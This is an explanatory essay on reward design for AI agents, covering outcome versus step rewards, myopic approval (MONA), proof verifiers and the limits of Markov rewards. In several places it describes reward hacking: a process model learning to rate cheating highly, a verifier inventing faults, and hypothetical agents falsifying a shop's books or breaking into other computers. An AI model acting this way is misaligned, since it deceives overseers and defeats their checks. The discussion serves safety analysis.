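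That model rates each step without seeing what happens next, as an overseer giving approval would. But it learned which steps to rate highly from results, so if cheating had passed the tests, it could have learned to rate cheating highly.

Outcome rewards alone can also work well. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that step rewards often compensate for too few attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 increases the chance of at least one success to learn from from 34% to 81%, with no change to the reward. They also gave no credit for partial success, because partial progress can lead an agent in the wrong direction.

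A 14-billion-parameter model was trained with outcome rewards on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday applications and a task can take dozens of turns. It completed 86.9% of the tasks in the normal test set and 67.6% in the challenge set, and in February 2026 it led the public ranking. The ranked systems use different models and test conditions, so the result shows that outcome rewards can suffice, but not that they are better. Making four times as many attempts also takes roughly four times as much computation per problem, and step rewards may be worth using just to avoid that extra computation.

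Model size may explain some of the disagreement. *The Horizon Gap* reports a study in which smaller models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler rewards.

For the safety proposals, the performance lost to a shorter horizon matters more than the benefit of extra feedback. *ProCredit* (2026) rewards an agent after each turn for the requirements that turn newly satisfied. When training gave less weight to later turns, the agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks. They did better at all three scales tested when later turns counted in full. Shortening the horizon therefore seems to reduce real performance, at least where the requirements describe what the user wants.

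ProCredit's agents had no overseer to tell them which early steps would help later, so this loss reflects a short horizon without far-sighted approval. None of the long-task experiments combined the two as MONA does, with ratings that don't depend on the results, so it is still unknown how much capability would be lost in that case.

### Accepting a method after the fact

Some results can be checked without judging how they were reached. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and for some of them a computer program checked every line of the proof. People can accept such a proof without having approved of the strategy beforehand or even finding it natural afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* had made the general point a year earlier that a reliable check can work however complicated the task is for people.

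We can't tell from these proofs which rewards produced the systems that found them. Accepting a result is also a separate decision from training on it, as with Christiano's particle accelerator. A developer could train an agent on approved steps, let it propose a proof that its overseer doesn't understand, and accept the proof because it passes the checker. An agent trained this way would be less likely to look for such proofs, but the developer could still use any it found.

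An exact check, such as a program that verifies a proof, can establish that a theorem is true, but it can't detect whether the agent broke into another company's computers to get the processing power to find the proof. Partial checks leave larger gaps. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which rewards agents for intermediate results that pass explicit tests, warns that passing a test establishes only the property tested, not that the final answer is right.

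## When the means are part of the goal

A bank that refuses to consider a loan applicant's nationality wants fair decisions as well as profit, so a method that raises profit by discriminating doesn't give the bank what it wants. Examples like this suggest that the maxim and the safety proposals don't conflict, because designers who follow the maxim reward what they want, and sometimes they want a particular method.

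Whether this removes the conflict depends on why the designer rewards the method. She might have any of three reasons:

- She wants the method for itself, as with a fair lending decision or a valid proof.
- The method is evidence that a result she can't see will be good.
- The method keeps the agent within what people can check.

She can find out which reason she has by asking whether she would still object to an unapproved method if she knew its consequences were good.

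| Why she rewards the method | Example | Would she still object? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants it for itself | Judging loan applicants without regard to nationality | Yes |
| It is evidence about a result she can't see | Checking how each medical study was done before relying on it | No |
| It keeps the agent within what she can check | Using only delivery schedules she understands | No |

In DeepMind's loan experiment, nationality predicted the correct label for every applicant, but the researchers still counted using it as a hack. A bank that ignored nationality only because it thought nationality was a poor predictor would have started using it given this data.

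The medical example comes from Ought's argument for supervising tasks whose results nobody can measure in time. A patient wants the review of iron supplements to leave out weak studies because she can't see in advance whether iron will help her. If she knew it would, she would have no reason to care how the studies were chosen. Similarly, the shop's owner turns down the delivery schedule she can't understand because it might have a hidden problem, and she would gladly use it if she knew it would double her profit.

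The test works only if "consequences" leaves out the method itself. Otherwise the bank could count an unfair decision as a bad consequence, and nobody would ever object to a method whose consequences were good.

Some objections are about both the outcome and the means. The owner doesn't want the agent to order goods with her password, partly because it might order the wrong things and partly because the money is hers to spend. If she knew that every order would be sensible, the first worry would disappear, but the second might not. Another owner might have only the first worry and give the agent the same ratings.

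### Right answers from wrong arguments

A student simplifying 16/64 can strike out both 6s and get 1/4, which is correct. Striking out both 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A reward for the final answer would give the student full marks on the first problem and encourage the same mistake on the second.

Someone who asks for a proof wants the argument itself, whereas an engineer who needs a number cares about the working only as evidence that the number is right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, write that proofs in mathematics are "not just a means to an end". A mathematician would reject an invalid proof of a theorem even if an infallible source told her the theorem was true. Grading the steps of a proof is therefore grading the product, which the maxim allows.

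Final answers can be a poor guide to the quality of the argument. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected model solutions that reached the correct final answer to contest problems, and had experienced contestants grade the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy on final answers, but when a solution also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the models.

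Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They tested 29 models on 200 inequality problems, and accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when the steps also had to be sound. But AI judges graded the steps, and the one that looked for calculation errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time.

These studies compare finished models, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the reward. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared two rewards directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true or false. One version earned full reward for a correct answer. The other had to write each step in a fixed format, listing its premises and conclusion, so that a program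 could check whether the conclusion followed. For a correct answer, it earned 1 if every step passed and 0.3 if any step failed.

| Reward during training | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Correct answer | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Correct answer and verified steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

Rewarding sound steps did not reduce the number of correct answers here. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound, so the figures in the last column are approximate, but the difference is very large.

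Outcome rewards can produce mostly sound reasoning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model whose training rewarded only final answers to logic problems. In 1,768 solutions with correct answers, 94.6% of the steps were logically sound, and in 89.4% of the solutions the final answer followed from the earlier steps. A model trained directly on correct proofs did somewhat better, with 98.2% and 97.7%. Findings may disagree because tasks differ in how easily a bad argument can reach the right answer. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so training on such questions often rewards reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

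A single reward for a whole solution gives its correct and incorrect steps the same credit or penalty. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 1,000 solutions by a small model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, while about half of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write such proofs by rewarding it with scores from another model, the verifier. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has small errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

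To train the verifier, the team had mathematicians score proofs of contest problems and rewarded the verifier for giving similar scores. This created the same problem for the verifier, which could still earn full reward if it gave a flawed proof the correct low score but invented the faults it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a further model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by this further model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

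The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gives itself, and $q$ the quality of its self-criticism, a response in the correct format earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw, so $s = 0$. The model earns 0 if it claims that the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it admits the flaw and describes it well. It earns 1 for a perfect proof that it correctly recognizes as perfect, so the best strategy is to find and fix the faults before answering.

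The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search in which it wrote, checked and revised many candidate proofs. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

A verifier's score is still a proxy for a valid proof. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which used DeepSeek's proof reward, describes that reward as closer to the real goal than a reward for final answers, but also more expensive and more vulnerable to flaws in the judge. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used much of the same reward design, without the self-grading, to train one model in a system that entered the 2026 Olympiad. The official graders gave the system 30 out of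 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifier and a separate panel of AI judges had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders gave one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI judges share a blind spot.

Models have become much more honest about failed proofs. In the 2025 corpus, models admitted they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a judge doesn't need to follow the mathematics. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, although the best open model sometimes did.

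Grading a proof is a different kind of supervision from approving an agent's steps. DeepSeek's verifier grades the finished proof, so training rewards whatever thinking led to a good one. The steps in the proof are part of the product, and nobody supervises the means the model used to find the proof.

### What a reward can express

The maxim separates what a designer wants from how the agent achieves it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines tasks in three ways that don't need this separation: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of *trajectories*, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. An ordering of trajectories can reflect how the agent reaches a goal, for example by ranking a safe route above a fast one.

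Abel and colleagues then ask whether a reward can express each task. To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward must give every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. They consider only *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They prove that each of these kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

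Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the shop's agent chooses a window display for weekdays and one for the weekend. The owner wants tea in one display and coffee in the other, and doesn't mind which comes first. Let $w$ be the reward for a weekday display and $e$ the reward for a weekend display, with $T$ for tea and $C$ for coffee.

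| Weekdays | Weekend | Acceptable? | Return for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | $w_T + \gamma e_C$ |
| Coffee | Tea | Yes | $w_C + \gamma e_T$ |
| Tea | Tea | No | $w_T + \gamma e_T$ |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | $w_C + \gamma e_C$ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to

$$w_T + w_C + \gamma(e_T + e_C)$$

and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be larger. No choice of the four rewards can therefore express what the owner wants. Running the shop for many weeks doesn't help, because this multiplies all four returns by the same number.

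Equal treatment has the same structure. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in nationality, and a bank is content to accept both or reject both, but not to accept only one. A Markov reward can make either accepting both or rejecting both the best policy, but it can't rank both of these above treating the applicants differently. The bank could avoid the problem by hiding nationality from the agent, which would then see two identical applications.

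*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. The reward can permit several actions in each state, but every combination of permitted actions across states must then be optimal. If tea and coffee are both permitted on weekdays and on weekends, all four combinations are optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal strategy.

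A Markov reward can, however, express any rule that lists the allowed actions in each state. The designer can give a reward of 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. This covers many rules about how to act, such as never using the owner's password. Markov rewards can't express rules where the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another.

Tasks that no reward can express turned up in nearly every setting when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail in another, even if each environment has some reward that works, so the designer needs to know where the agent will act.

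Approval has the same limit if the overseer considers only the current state when she rates an action, because her ratings also amount to a menu for each state when the agent is myopic. An overseer who remembers the weekday display can do better, because she can rate tea low at the weekend if it was already in the window.

Later work adds memory to the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a *reward machine* stores just enough of the past to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. For the window, the machine only has to store one word, "tea" or "coffee". Reward machines have a fixed number of internal states, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to tasks that require counting, such as never paying more refunds than customers have requested.

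A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state) can be characterized by some combination of rewards. The owner could count tea displays and coffee displays separately and require some of each, ruling out both unacceptable policies.

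According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), Bowling and colleagues (2023) found that a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. This result holds under certain assumptions about what it means to prefer one policy to another.

Abel and Ho treat reward as a language whose meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. On this view, we can't tell whether a designer has specified a method just from which events earn reward. The shaping rewards for drafts rewarded the agent for a step but left the best policy unchanged, so they had the same meaning as the reward for the order alone. The rewards of 0 and −1 also apply to single steps, but they specify how the agent should act. This view fits the evidence that people use reward mainly to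 communicate, although a designer still has to find numbers that the agent will interpret as she intended.

The maxim is still good advice for chess, where captures matter only as a way to win. It gives no reason to leave fairness out of a reward for lending, since fairness is part of what the bank wants. But these theorems assume that the designer can already say which policies are acceptable, so they offer little help with the main concern of the safety proposals, methods that nobody foresaw.

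### Refusing a better method

The conflict with the maxim returns when an overseer rewards a method only because she can check it. She still wants the result, so she loses something she wanted whenever she rejects a method that would have produced a better result, even if we say that she has a different goal.

Suppose the approved way of running the shop earns £1,000 a month. The agent proposes a plan that the owner can't understand, and with probability $p$ it will really earn £2,000. Otherwise it only falsifies the books, and the shop earns nothing. She should accept it if

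$$2000\,p > 1000$$

which requires $p$ to be above 50%. If a bad plan would instead cost her £98,000, it would leave her £99,000 worse off than the approved method, while a good plan would leave her only £1,000 better off. She should then accept only if $p$ is above 99%.

Refusing can therefore be sensible even if most of the plans she refuses are good. If 95% are good, her rule costs her £1,000 a month in 19 cases out of 20 and prevents a disaster in the other. The lost money is like an insurance premium, which is a real cost even if buying the insurance was the right decision.

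One reply is that people may want to understand a decision for its own sake. A benefits office might owe claimants reasons they can follow, and it could object to an unexplained decision even if it knew the decision was correct. Making decisions people can understand is part of such an office's goal. But the case for MONA rests mostly on the danger that a plan nobody can evaluate will be harmful. An overseer whose only worry is that danger would accept the plan if she knew it was safe.

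The right response to better checking also depends on the reason for rewarding approved means. If an outside auditor could confirm that the delivery schedule saves money and does no harm, the owner should start using it. A forecaster can rely less on approved methods once enough results have come in, if the agent couldn't influence those results. But the bank should keep its rule about nationality no matter how well it can predict who will repay a loan.
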